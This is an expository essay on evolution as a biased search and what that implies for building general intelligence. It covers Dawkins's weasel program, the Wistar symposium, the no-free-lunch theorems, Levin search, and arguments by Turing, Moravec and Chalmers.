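# Evolution as biased search: what it implies for evolving or designing a general intelligence

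## Random search, biased search and seed AI: the basic ideas

Evolution by natural selection is the process in which inherited variants that leave more offspring become more common over the generations. It produced human intelligence without foresight. Researchers in artificial intelligence have long taken this as evidence that people might also create a general intelligence, meaning one that can learn and reason across many kinds of problem, either by imitating evolution on computers or by designing a mind directly. How strong this evidence is depends on what kind of process evolution is. If evolution were a random shuffling of molecules that happened once to yield a brain, engineers could learn very little from it. They could learn more if it had a strong tendency to produce brains and they knew where that tendency came from.

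A *search space* is the set of all candidates that a search could try, such as all genomes or all computer programs of a given length. Such sets are enormous. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Richard Dawkins (1986) gave the example of one of the four chains in haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood. The chain has 146 links, each of which can be any of 20 amino acids, so there are about 10¹⁹⁰ possible chains.

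*Unbiased random search* draws candidates uniformly from the search space and ignores earlier results. If one candidate in a billion is good enough, finding it takes a billion draws on average. *Search bias*, a neutral term here, is anything that makes a search try some candidates more often than uniform drawing would. In *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) define a search's bias towards a target as its average chance of success per try, minus the chance that uniform drawing would give. They prove that a search with zero bias towards its target does no better than chance, and that bias sums to zero over all targets of the same size. The second result is similar in spirit to the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no search method beats another across all possible problems. A search that favours some targets must therefore disfavour others,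 so calling evolution "biased" tells us little unless we also say what it is biased towards.

Biologists often picture evolution as a search across a *fitness landscape*, an image that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each candidate is a point whose height is its fitness, and candidates that are one change apart lie next to each other. *Mutation* makes a changed copy and so moves to a nearby point. *Selection* keeps some points and discards others. The most important distinction is between single-step and cumulative selection. In what Dawkins calls *single-step selection*, candidates are sorted once, as a sieve sorts pebbles. In *cumulative selection*, the survivors of one round are the starting material of the next, so each improvement becomes the base for further changes. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) reduces the requirements to variation, a difference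 in how long different states persist, and enough continuity that each state persists about as well as its recent predecessors. On this account, neither a population nor reproduction is necessary, and a single object that changes in place can qualify.

### A sentence of 28 characters

Dawkins illustrated the difference with a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, each of which can be any of 27 symbols (26 capital letters and a space). That gives 27²⁸ possible strings, about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, and a monkey typing at random would need that many attempts on average to produce the line. Dawkins had his computer start from a random string, copy it repeatedly with occasional errors, choose the copy closest to the target, and breed from that one. Three runs reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations.

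He did not report how many copies each generation contained, so the book gives no count of trials. Wesley Elsberry, a biologist and computer scientist, gives a count for his own program in *The “Weasel” Saga*. The program makes 250 copies per generation and redraws each character with probability 1/27, or about one character per copy. In the run he printed, it produced the target sentence in generation 41, after 10,250 strings.

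The gain over random search is the size of the space divided by the number of strings tried. Here it is about 1.2 × 10³⁶. An earlier script by Elsberry, from 1997, printed this gain at the end of every run. Factors this large are easier to handle as logarithms. The *bits of bias* of a search are the base-2 logarithm of its gain over unbiased random search, so each bit halves the number of trials needed. Finding the sentence is a problem of 133.1 bits, and 10,250 trials amount to 13.3 bits, so the search has 119.8 bits of bias.

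Most copies are worse than their parent, so selection makes progress by keeping the rare ones that are better. Elsberry gives a formula for the expected change in the number of correct letters from parent to copy, and it turns negative as soon as the parent has two letters right. With 20 right, the average copy loses 0.7 of a letter. But about one copy in 190 keeps all 20 and gains another, and with 250 copies per generation, about three generations in four contain at least one such copy. Raising the mutation rate would not help. At a rate of 1, every character changes at random, so copies inherit nothing from their parent and the program is searching at random, like the monkey.

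One run is weak evidence of the typical count, though a second published run had a similar count. High Altitude Observatory's *The power of Natural Selection* describes a search for a shortened, 23-character version of the line, with ten copies per generation and a mutation rate of 0.01. It took 1,240 generations, or 12,400 trials. Because the space is smaller (about 8.3 × 10³² strings), the bias is only 96 bits for nearly the same amount of work. The number of bits therefore depends on the space and the target as well as the search, so a figure from one problem can't be applied to another.

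### What the example leaves out

Dawkins himself called the model "misleading in important ways". The program compares every string with a distant goal written in by the programmer, whereas natural selection has no goal and depends only on survival and reproduction in the present.

This defect is real but removable. Elsberry's and Dawkins's programs are toy cases of *evolutionary computation*, the family of computer methods that vary candidates, score them and build on the better ones. Most such methods contain no description of the answer. In *War of the Weasels*, Thomas (2010) describes writing one to find the shortest network of straight lines joining a given set of points. His scoring rule checks whether a network connects all the points and adds up its length. For one arrangement of six points, Thomas expected a symmetrical "double bowtie" 1,839 units long, but the program found a shorter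 network, which turned out to be the true solution. Dozens of hours of random guessing, at 8,000 networks per second, found nothing nearly as good as the designs that the evolutionary program produced every ninety seconds.

Like the weasel program, Thomas's program still gives partial credit. A slightly shorter network scores slightly better, just as a string with one more correct letter does. Nearly all of the 120 bits depend on this. If selection rewarded only complete words, keeping each word once it was right, chance would need about 27⁸, or 280 billion, trials to produce the eight letters of "Methinks" alone. If selection rewarded only the complete sentence, the search would not be biased at all.

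A related assumption is that every intermediate string can reproduce. Arthur illustrates the point with the puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. This takes four changes if any string is allowed in between, but five if every step must be an English word (HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL). Under the English-word rule, other pairs of words may have no path between them. Arthur calculates the waiting time for a single string whose letters stay fixed once correct, both when the letters can become correct in any order and when only one order is viable. The table applies his formulas to the 28-character sentence and compares the results with the other cases.

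| Search for the 28-character sentence | Trials | Bits of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased random search | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 0 |
| Credit for complete words only | about 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 95 |
| Elsberry's run | 10,250 | 120 |
| Arthur's formula, one viable order | about 730 | 124 |
| Arthur's formula, any order | about 105 | 126 |

Having only one viable path slows the search by a factor of seven, which is small compared with 10⁴⁰. Without any path of small rewarded steps, the search loses nearly all its advantage over random search. Dawkins argued that living things usually do have such paths, since even half an eye may reveal the direction of a predator. A program whose author built in such steps cannot support that claim about biology.

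### Where a search gets its bias

Bias can enter a search through the variants that arise, through the choice of which variants to keep, and through the encoding of candidates.

Elsberry's program picks replacement letters with equal probability, without favouring the right ones, but its variants are near-copies of the current string, so it tries similar strings far more often than others. A *mutation operator*, the rule or system that produces new variants, can be much more biased than this. For example, a human editor who suspected that the string was English would propose ETH after M long before XQJ.

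Selection is the most familiar source but not the only one, although people often write as if it were. In the weasel program, selection achieves nothing without a low mutation rate. If the mutation rate is 1, the search is random even with selection. Low mutation isn't enough either, because if the parent is chosen at random, the string wanders through the space with no tendency to approach the target sentence. The 120 bits come from selection and low mutation together and cannot be divided between them.

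Encoding is the easiest to overlook. Thomas's program works on strings of characters that specify some extra junction points, their positions inside a square, and which points to connect, so every string produces a network of lines. Dawkins's "biomorphs" restrict the search further. Nine numbers, the "genes", control a rule for drawing a tree whose branches repeatedly split in two, and one of them sets how many times the branches split. No setting of the nine yields a scatter of dots, although scatters make up almost all of the pictures that a grid of black and white squares could show. The encoding excludes them before any selection takes place. In organisms, the corresponding relation between genetic sequences and the structures or behaviours they produce is called the *genotype-phenotype map*.

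The encoding also determines which candidates are neighbours. If a program stored the *Hamlet* line in a cipher where changing one symbol scrambled the whole text, the same mutation and selection would be useless, because a mutated copy of a good string would be no better than a new random string.

### Seed AI

A *seed AI* is an AI built to understand and improve its own design, with or without human help, so that its improvements help it make further ones. This loop is called *recursive self-improvement*. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site mostly about reasoning and AI, credits the term to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and defines it more narrowly: a general intelligence that rewrites its own source code without human intervention, perhaps starting from a very low level.

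In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky describes natural selection and human intelligence as search processes that hit very small targets in large spaces, targets that would be improbable only if drawn at random. He argues that both processes have themselves stayed nearly constant. Genes seldom alter how natural selection works (sexual recombination is one of the few exceptions he gives), and scientists do not rebuild their brains. He compares the history of life to a jumper who leaps from island to island but never changes its legs. A seed AI, by contrast, would revise the sources of its own bias, namely how it proposes and judges changes and how it represents designs. This would not necessarily lead to rapid growth, and Yudkowsky grants that a system too weak to improve itself significantly would get nowhere.

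### Three questions

Is evolution better modelled as a strongly biased search than as an unbiased random one? Did its bias make complex intelligence a likely result? What do the answers imply for designing a seed AI? Writers on the subject sometimes move from one question to the next without a separate argument, which is tempting because a yes to each makes a yes to the next a little easier to believe.

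It does not establish it, however. A bias of 120 bits nearly solves a 133-bit problem, but finding one particular haemoglobin chain is a 631-bit problem, and a search with 120 bits of bias towards that chain would still need more than 10¹⁵⁰ trials. (Many other chains might serve as well, which would make the target larger and the problem smaller, but we cannot infer the size of the target from the size of the space.) The bias may also favour other targets. A process could be very good at finding bacteria that divide quickly and, for that very reason, rarely search near brains. Human existence does not settle the matter either, because of an *observation selection effect*: observers can only find themselves where observers arose, however unlikely that was.

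Even if evolution was likely to produce intelligence given a planet and a few billion years, engineers have neither, and a result that is nearly certain on that scale can take far too many resources to reproduce. It is also possible that evolution reached intelligence by a fluke but that designers will find it manageable. Yudkowsky (2002) gives a reason in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, arguing that evolution builds only what is immediately advantageous, while designers can plan several parts together.

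The *Hamlet* sentence is a small example of such an advantage. *Efficient Per Query Information Extraction from a Hamming Oracle* (Ewert, Montañez and colleagues, 2010) compares ways of finding a hidden phrase using only the number of mismatched letters. (Two of its four authors, William Dembski and Robert Marks, advocate intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer, but the mathematics does not depend on that view.) The paper's best practical method first submits a string of all A's, then one of all B's, and so on, to learn how often each letter occurs, and then works out the letter in each position one by one. For the *Hamlet* sentence this takes a few hundred queries at most, while Elsberry's program took ten thousand. The method's designer knew exactly what the score measured and how it depended on each letter, but nobody has a comparable description of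 general intelligence.

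## Does selection beat random search? From the Wistar symposium to the no-free-lunch theorems, 1966-2024

In April 1966 a group of mathematicians, physicists and biologists met at the Wistar Institute, a biology research centre in Philadelphia, to argue about whether chance and selection could have produced living things. The idea came from two picnics near Geneva the summer before, where four mathematically minded guests told two biologists that they doubted the standard theory of evolution. *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution* (Moorhead and Kaplan, 1967) contains the talks and the discussions, some of them heated. Two speakers, Murray Eden and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, argued that random changes to a genetic text, guided only by selection, could not plausibly have built organisms.

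Eden, a professor of electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began with the size of the search space. There are about 10³²⁵ possible proteins of 250 amino acids. To estimate how many protein molecules could ever have existed, he imagined a layer of living cells one centimetre thick covering the earth for ten billion years, with each molecule lasting a second. This generous estimate gave 10⁵² molecules, a negligible fraction of the space. Eden thought evolution could still have found useful proteins if they were so common that almost any chain would do something, or if the space had strong regularities that led from one useful protein to another. He doubted the first possibility because the known useful proteins were too similar in their proportions of amino acids.

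Sewall Wright, the geneticist who introduced the fitness landscape, thought the number of possible sequences was largely irrelevant. In twenty questions, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one object from about a million. Wright calculated that fewer than 1,250 answers would pick out one of Eden's proteins; the exact minimum is 1,081. He granted that the analogy was imperfect. A good question rules out half of the remaining objects, while a mutation tests only one sequence, and the result is informative about other sequences only if similar sequences tend to have similar fitness.

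Eden replied that the length of the path worried him. He counted at least 120 single mutations between the alpha and beta chains of human haemoglobin, which probably have a common ancestor. If every mutation on the shortest path were an improvement and selection were as strong as possible, the change would take about 2.7 million generations, which he considered "not implausible". But a lineage guided only by improvement would not follow the shortest path, and he expected the real path to be many orders of magnitude longer, though he gave no estimate. This argument treats the beta chain as a target, though any other useful descendant would have done as well.

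Schützenberger, a mathematician at the University of Paris, raised a problem that extra time would not solve. He knew of no principle by which changing a few letters of a genome would produce an organism that looks and works much the same. Without one, selection would be useless, as it is when the *Hamlet* line is stored in a scrambling cipher. He cited computer programs as evidence that small changes to a text rarely have small effects. He said that a program whose text is changed at random "just jams", with a chance below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of computing anything at all.

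Richard Lewontin, a population geneticist, answered that some substitutions of a single amino acid destroy an enzyme, but others only shift the acidity at which it works best, and a large proportion leave a working molecule. Alex Fraser, who simulated genetics on computers, reported that selection found good answers surprisingly fast among 2³⁰ or 3³⁰ genotypes, but Eden pointed out that nobody could run such a test on 2³⁰⁰. Richard Levins suggested that evolution had itself shaped the relation between genes and bodies. Schützenberger thought this made the problem harder, because random changes would then have had to find a good relation as well.

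In Moorhead and Kaplan's record, the two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Schützenberger accepted that life works and that many mutations are harmless. He wanted a general principle that would explain why, so that he could reproduce the effect in another material. Eden held that "the character of the constraint" makes evolution possible. Nobody at the meeting defended unbiased random search. The participants disagreed about whether known biology already explained the bias or whether biologists needed a new principle. Later accounts sometimes miss this distinction. MacTutor's *Schützenberger's opposition to Darwinism* reproduces a tribute crediting him with showing that a theory based on "uniformly randomly occurring mutations" cannot be true. That is correct, but lineages do not sample genomes uniformly, because each generation starts from parents that survived and reproduced.

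### Paths between working proteins

An answer to Eden already existed for proteins. In *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution*, Maynard Smith (1962) had compared evolution to the word game that Arthur plays with HEAD and TAIL, in which players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time. His example turned WORD into GENE through WORE, GORE and GONE. In *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, Maynard Smith (1970) used the game again to answer the biologist Frank Salisbury, who had made an argument much like Eden's in 1969.

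Maynard Smith derived a condition for evolution to move between working proteins. Let N be the number of proteins that one mutation can make from a working protein, and let f be the fraction of them that are at least as good as the original in some environment. A working protein then has fN working neighbours on average. If fN is below 1, paths soon run out, and working proteins form small islands, like the words ALSO and ALTO. If fN is above 1, the number of proteins within reach tends to grow with every step, forming a large connected network. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 possible single substitutions, of which the genetic code allows roughly 1,000 in one mutation, so evolution needs about one in a thousand of these neighbours to be a working protein.

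Even above this threshold, some useful proteins may be out of reach. An editor's note to the 1962 essay gives the inaccessible fraction p as the solution of p = exp[(p − 1)fN], assuming working neighbours are scattered independently. About 82% of working proteins are inaccessible at fN = 1.1, 20% at fN = 2, and under 1% at fN = 5. Both sides of the debate accept the threshold itself. In *A percolation theory analysis of continuous functional paths in protein sequence space*, Miller (2024) found by simulation that long paths become common when the density of working sequences reaches about 1/N, which is the same condition. Miller is affiliated with the Biologic Institute, a laboratory associated with the intelligent-design movement.

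The one-in-a-thousand requirement applies to the neighbours of working proteins, not to all sequences. Maynard Smith thought the fraction of all sequences that work was probably much lower, because a sequence next to a working protein is much more likely to work than one picked at random. *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness* calls this tendency *genetic correlations*. Evolution depends on it. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, and *Graph-based representations in modern protein science* points out that if the working ones were scattered at random, a search would almost never find one.

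Schützenberger had also objected that a path can exist without a search being likely to find it. This is a fair point, and the word game illustrates it. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* models a population that mutates through the network of four-letter English words. Populations travel easily from WORD to GENE because the path runs through the network's well-connected core. They hardly ever complete the equally valid path OPUS, ONUS, ANUS, ANTS, ARTS, because most mutations along it produce nonsense. For real proteins, *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* reports that high-fitness paths can join related proteins whose sequences have little in common. How well connected protein space is as a whole remains uncertain.

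### The no-free-lunch theorem

The Wistar participants had no general theory of when one search beats another. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, supplied one. In their framework a problem is a function that assigns a value to every point of a finite search space. A search is a rule that picks the next unvisited point on the basis of the points and values it has seen so far. Let d be any sequence of values that a search might see in its first m trials. For any two searches a₁ and a₂,

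Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over all possible functions f. It follows that all searches have the same average performance across all problems, whatever measure of performance one applies to the values they have seen. To find the highest point, going downhill is on average as good as going uphill.

A small example shows why. Three points, A, B and C, each have the value 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. One search visits the points in the order A, B, C and another in the order C, B, A. Each stops when it finds a 1 or has visited all three points.

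| Values at A, B, C | Trials in order A, B, C | Trials in order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Whichever point a search visits first, four of the eight functions have a 1 there and four have a 0. Suppose it finds a 0. Four functions remain possible, and at each unvisited point two of them have a 1 and two have a 0. After the second visit, two functions remain, one with a 1 at the last point and one with a 0. The values found so far never make a 1 more likely at one unvisited point than at another, so no rule for choosing the next point can improve the chance of finding a 1 there. This is also true when the choice depends on earlier values, for example when a search visits B after a 1 and C after a 0. Over the eight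 functions, every search produces each of the eight possible sequences of values exactly once. The same argument holds with more points and more values.

The theorem counts only visits to new points. In one respect this makes evolution look more efficient than it is, because natural populations constantly revisit old ones. Wright said at Wistar that in a species as numerous as ours, every single-step mutation from the common forms of a gene recurs in every generation. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that searches which revisit points do not satisfy the theorem's conditions. If all functions were equally likely, a search that repeats itself would do worse than one that works through a list of points.

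### Which problems fall under the theorem

The theorem also holds for some smaller classes of functions. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that if each function in a class is equally likely, all searches perform equally well by every measure exactly when the class is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling any function's values among the points always produces a function in the class.

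In the three-point example, the functions with exactly one 1 form such a class. Any order of search finds the 1 in two trials on average. Now suppose that for some physical reason the 1 can never be at B. The class is no longer closed, because swapping the values at A and B turns 1, 0, 0 into 0, 1, 0, which the class no longer contains. A search in the order A, C, B now takes 1.5 trials on average, and one that starts with B takes 2.5. A single restriction is enough for one search to beat another, provided the search happens to suit the restriction.

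Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the closed classes. With |X| points and |Y| values, there are 2^(C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|)) − 1 of them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. That is 15 of the 255 possible classes in the three-point example, and 511 of about 10⁷⁷ with eight points and two values.

This count alone proves little about nature, because the classes of problems found there need not be a random sample. Igel and Toussaint's second argument is stronger. In many real problems, neighbouring candidates cannot differ in value by as much as the best candidate differs from the worst. A class of problems with this limit cannot be closed under permutation, since some shuffle of the values would put the best next to the worst. A limit on the number of local minima has the same effect if it is below the largest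 number that shuffling could produce.

*Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) studies functions of many variables that are sums of terms with only two variables each. Many energy functions in physics have this form because they add up the interactions between pairs of particles. The paper gives an example with six binary variables, and so 64 points, in which shuffling the values produces a function that no such sum can express, so the theorem does not apply to this class. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) gives a condition on neighbouring solutions under which a search that moves between neighbours beats blind search.

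In a class closed under permutation, a good candidate's neighbours are no more likely to be good than any other points, so the genetic correlations that evolution relies on cannot exist on average. Lewontin's enzymes were therefore already evidence that the theorem's assumption does not describe biology.

It does not follow that any search with some structure to exploit will exploit it. Wolpert and Macready write the probability of a result as a sum over functions,

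P(d) = Σ P(d | f, m, a) P(f),

where P(f) is the probability that f is the problem at hand. The first factor describes the search and the second describes the world, and the sum is large only if the two are large for the same functions. They describe this as alignment between search and problem. Knowing that the world has some regularity is no reason to prefer one search over another. An engineer has to know which regularity it is and build it into the search. An evolving population does not have to know anything, but its way of searching must still fit.

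### When simple problems are more likely

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extended the theorem to any distribution of functions, including those with unequal probabilities. All searches perform equally well on average exactly when functions that are shuffled versions of each other have the same probability. Would a good general search be possible if simple functions were more probable than complicated ones, but no particular kind of function was favoured?

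*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives each function f a probability proportional to 2 to the power −K(f), where K(f) is the function's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A function one bit simpler is therefore twice as likely. Feeding random coin flips to a universal computer produces the same distribution over functions, up to a constant factor, so the distribution suits a world in which some unknown program generates the problems.

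Under this distribution some searches do beat others, but not by much. If performance is the number of trials needed to find the maximum, Everitt and colleagues proved that under weak assumptions no computable search does much better than random. For any given search program, one can construct a bad problem by running the program on a function that is 0 everywhere and noting which point it visits last. The function that is 1 at that point and 0 everywhere else has a short description, because the search program itself identifies the point. This function therefore keeps a fixed share of the probability however large the space becomes, and the search has to visit every point to find its maximum.

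Simplicity alone is therefore too weak a regularity, because a very simple function can still give no clue to where its peak is. Evolution needs a more specific property, that good candidates are near other good candidates. The result also concerns finding the very best point, which evolution never had to do.

A preference for simplicity seems to help more in learning from data than in finding a maximum. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that the labels in real data sets compress well. If labels were assigned uniformly at random, at most about one labelling in 2ᵏ could be compressed by k bits, so large savings would practically never occur. They also found that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns, even before training, and that networks designed for images can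 learn from unrelated tabular data. The learners and the data appear to share a bias toward simplicity, which is why one kind of method works on so many problems.

### Does the bias need a designer?

In *The Legacy of the Wistar Conference*, Rosenhouse (2022) rejects the mathematical challenges of 1966 and discusses how they shaped later mathematical arguments against evolution. After 1997, such arguments could draw on the no-free-lunch theorems. William Dembski, an intelligent-design advocate, named a book *No Free Lunch* and argued that since no evolutionary algorithm beats blind search on average, any that succeeds must rely on information from elsewhere.

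Marks, Dembski and Ewert (2017), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics*, measure this information in bits. If blind search succeeds with probability p and another search succeeds with probability q, the second search has log₂(q/p) bits of *active information*. This is the same measure as the bits of bias, but calculated from probabilities of success instead of numbers of trials. For example, if blind search succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and a better search succeeds once in 10, the better search has log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of active information.

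To explain where the better search came from, the book treats choosing a search as a search in its own right. Averaged over all possible searches, the probability of success is still 1 in 1,000. At most one search in 100 can therefore have a 1 in 10 chance of success, because a larger share would by itself raise the average above 1 in 1,000. Finding such a search by picking at random takes at least 100 picks on average, so it requires at least the 6.6 bits of information that the better search adds. The book calls this conservation of information, and its preface concludes that all current models of evolution "require information from an external designer".

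The calculation is correct, and it agrees with the proof by Montañez and colleagues that bias sums to zero over all targets of the same size. The conclusion is fairly harmless for computer models, since people did write their scoring rules and encodings. But the 6.6-bit figure applies only if the search is picked at random from all possible searches, and there is no reason to think that nature picked one that way.

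The mathematician Olle Häggström made this point in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007). Drawing a fitness function uniformly from all possible ones is an assumption about the world, and it has absurd consequences. It makes the fitness of neighbouring genomes independent, so a child with one new mutation would have no better prospects than a creature with a random genome. Yet every human is born with dozens of new mutations, and most people are healthy. Chemistry explains much of this, because a protein with one substitution still has nearly all its atoms, and the same forces act on them.

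Thomas English, a computer scientist, raised a different objection. He calculated that random search would work very well if fitness functions were uniformly distributed. The chance that 916 random draws include at least one candidate better than 99% of the space is 1 − 0.99⁹¹⁶, or 99.99%, however large the space is. Anyone who accepts the uniform assumption must therefore accept that good candidates are easy to find. *Intelligent Design explained*, a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary theory, collects these figures. It also quotes a commenter who concedes their weakness, which is that good candidates are much rarer than bad ones in most real problems. A candidate in the top 1% may not be very good, since in the 28-character example it needs only four or five correct letters.

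English's other reply addresses the alleged designer more directly. A search cannot tune itself to a single problem in advance, but an automatic procedure can adjust the search's settings from one run to the next to suit a recurring kind of problem. The fit between search and problem can then improve without anyone's foresight. Levins had suggested something similar at Wistar.

Marks and his co-authors could then ask why physical laws produce fitness landscapes on which nearby points have similar heights. The question is reasonable, but the theorems don't help answer it. They show that a search that beats chance must have a bias that fits its problem. They don't show that somebody put the bias there, and laws of chemistry that act the same way in every generation are enough to make neighbouring proteins behave similarly.

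### What prior knowledge is worth

A simple formula gives the time needed to find a program, and shows how much a good bias shortens it. In 1973 Leonid Levin, a Soviet mathematician, described a way to search all programs for one that solves a given problem, provided that a computer can check proposed solutions. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, later made the method central to his plans for AI. Each program gets a prior probability, which expresses how promising it looks before testing, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. The search runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the computing time equal to its probability. If the right program has probability p and needs time t to run and pass the check, the search finds it within a total time of t/p.

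A real computer cannot run infinitely many programs at once, so it works in rounds. In round k, a program with probability p starts afresh and gets 2ᵏp steps, and the search skips programs that would get less than one step. Because the probabilities add up to at most 1, the round takes at most 2ᵏ steps. The right program finishes in the first round in which 2ᵏp is at least t, when 2ᵏ is less than 2t/p. All rounds up to and including that one take less than twice 2ᵏ steps in total, so the search takes fewer than 4t/p steps, which is of order t/p, ignoring the cost of switching between programs.

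The usual choice is to give a program of n bits the probability 2⁻ⁿ, as if coin flips had written it. Suppose the shortest program that solves a problem has 100 bits and takes a microsecond to run and check. Then 1/p is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and t/p is about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. Now suppose the programmer knows the field and uses a language with short names for the field's common operations, so that the same program has only 30 bits. The language has then contributed 70 bits of bias, which reduces 1/p to about 1.07 billion and t/p to 18 minutes.

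Such a language cannot give every program a short code, because at most 2³⁰ programs, about a billion, can have codes of 30 bits. If the programmer had been wrong about the field and the language had lengthened the right program from 100 bits to 130, the search would have taken a billion times longer. Nobody knows p or t for a program with general intelligence, so the formula cannot be used to forecast how long it would take to find one. It does show why a designer's knowledge could matter more than faster computers, since knowledge that shortens the program's code by ten bits saves as much time as a machine a thousand times faster.

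The formula can also be used to calculate how much time intermediate steps save. Suppose the 100-bit program can be built in ten stages of 10 bits each, and a test can identify the right 10 bits at every stage. Each stage then has 1,024 possibilities, so the whole search needs at most 10,240 trials and takes about a hundredth of a second, even without the better language. Solomonoff hoped to train machines this way, on a sequence of problems in which each solution leaves only a short search for the next.

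## The case for designing a mind instead of evolving one, 1950-2013

Solomonoff's plan to train a machine on a sequence of problems had a forerunner in the work of the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). Turing had proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, and asked how to write a program that could play it well. He would have been surprised if the program needed more than 10⁹ binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people working steadily for fifty years could write that much "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", but he wanted a quicker way.

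Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect the first child machine to be good, so an experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

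Turing hoped that the experimenter would be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent observer should recognise a better machine sooner. The experimenter can also make non-random changes, since someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a way to fix it. Turing was therefore adding bias both to the choice of which variants to keep and to the mutation operator that produces them.

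Turing's remark about teaching explains why it is worth finding the cause of a failure. If a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. Turing wanted his machine to understand orders in some language so that it would need fewer of either. Natural selection has no equivalent of these orders, and an animal's death does not show which of its genes was at fault.

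Turing still used chance in his plan. He regarded learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. Because many different behaviours probably would, he preferred random trials to working through a list, which might begin with a long stretch of failures. He also assumed that the child's mind is simple, like a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that something like it would be easy to program. He offered no evidence for this. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Later disagreements about designing a mind are largely about how much is built into it before it starts learning.

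### What evolution built, engineers can build

While Turing used evolution as a model of slow progress, the roboticist Hans Moravec used it as evidence that the problem can be solved. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he noted that finding the best combination of parts usually means examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. But a designer can work in stages, first finding good subassemblies and then combining them. This saves effort for the same reason that Solomonoff's short stages do, although the result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design.

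Moravec pointed out that the same arithmetic applies to evolution, which must also have built in stages, from amino acids through proteins and cells to animals. He concluded that if we find something in nature, designing something as good is "not an impossibly difficult task". His favourite comparison was flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that it was possible, and people far surpassed these animals within a few decades of the first aeroplanes.

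The arithmetic supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that a path of manageable stages must exist, because evolution could not have searched all the combinations at once. Engineers would still have to find that path or another one, and they would need a way to tell a good subassembly from a bad one before the whole machine works. An animal with only some of the parts of a brain is tested by whether it survives, but it is much less obvious how engineers would test a partly built mind.

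The files of John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", include a set of notes on an earlier version of the argument, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). The notes are generally optimistic, like Moravec's argument, but reject his claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. They say that existing ideas might be inadequate even with a billion times the computing power, and that existing computers might already be sufficient if programmed well enough. They also make a point that later writers would develop, that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Designers therefore have extra routes to intelligence, but they may not be able to follow the one evolution took.

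Moravec later relied more on the evolutionary route. In his book *Mind Children*, he described Darwinian evolution as a process that "learns from the past but is blind to the future". In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he argued that engineers could do without great theories, because natural intelligence arose in small steps through a chain of viable animals and robots could develop in the same way. Developing robots would be easier, he wrote, because engineers could use the history of vertebrate nervous systems as a map. He calculated that the memory of large computers had grown as much in each decade as the largest nervous systems had in every hundred million years, which is ten million times as fast. However, this compares only the sizes of memories and brains, and a computer with as many bits as a brain has neurons may have no intelligent program to run.

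In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned this line of thought into an argument with two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution produced it, people can produce it too, before long. He concluded that human-level AI will exist before long unless something prevents it. He defended the second premise by arguing that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be much faster.

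Chalmers also considered the objection that evolution might have needed a non-mechanical process, enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate. In response, he specified in both premises that evolution produced intelligence mechanically and without miracles. A critic who believes in extraordinary luck must then deny the first premise instead of the second. This makes the argument clearer but doesn't show that luck was unnecessary. Shulman and Bostrom object that human existence can't show this either, because of the observation selection effect. The rewording also doesn't answer the objection about a complicated history, since a mechanical process can still depend on four billion years of accumulated results that engineers do not have.

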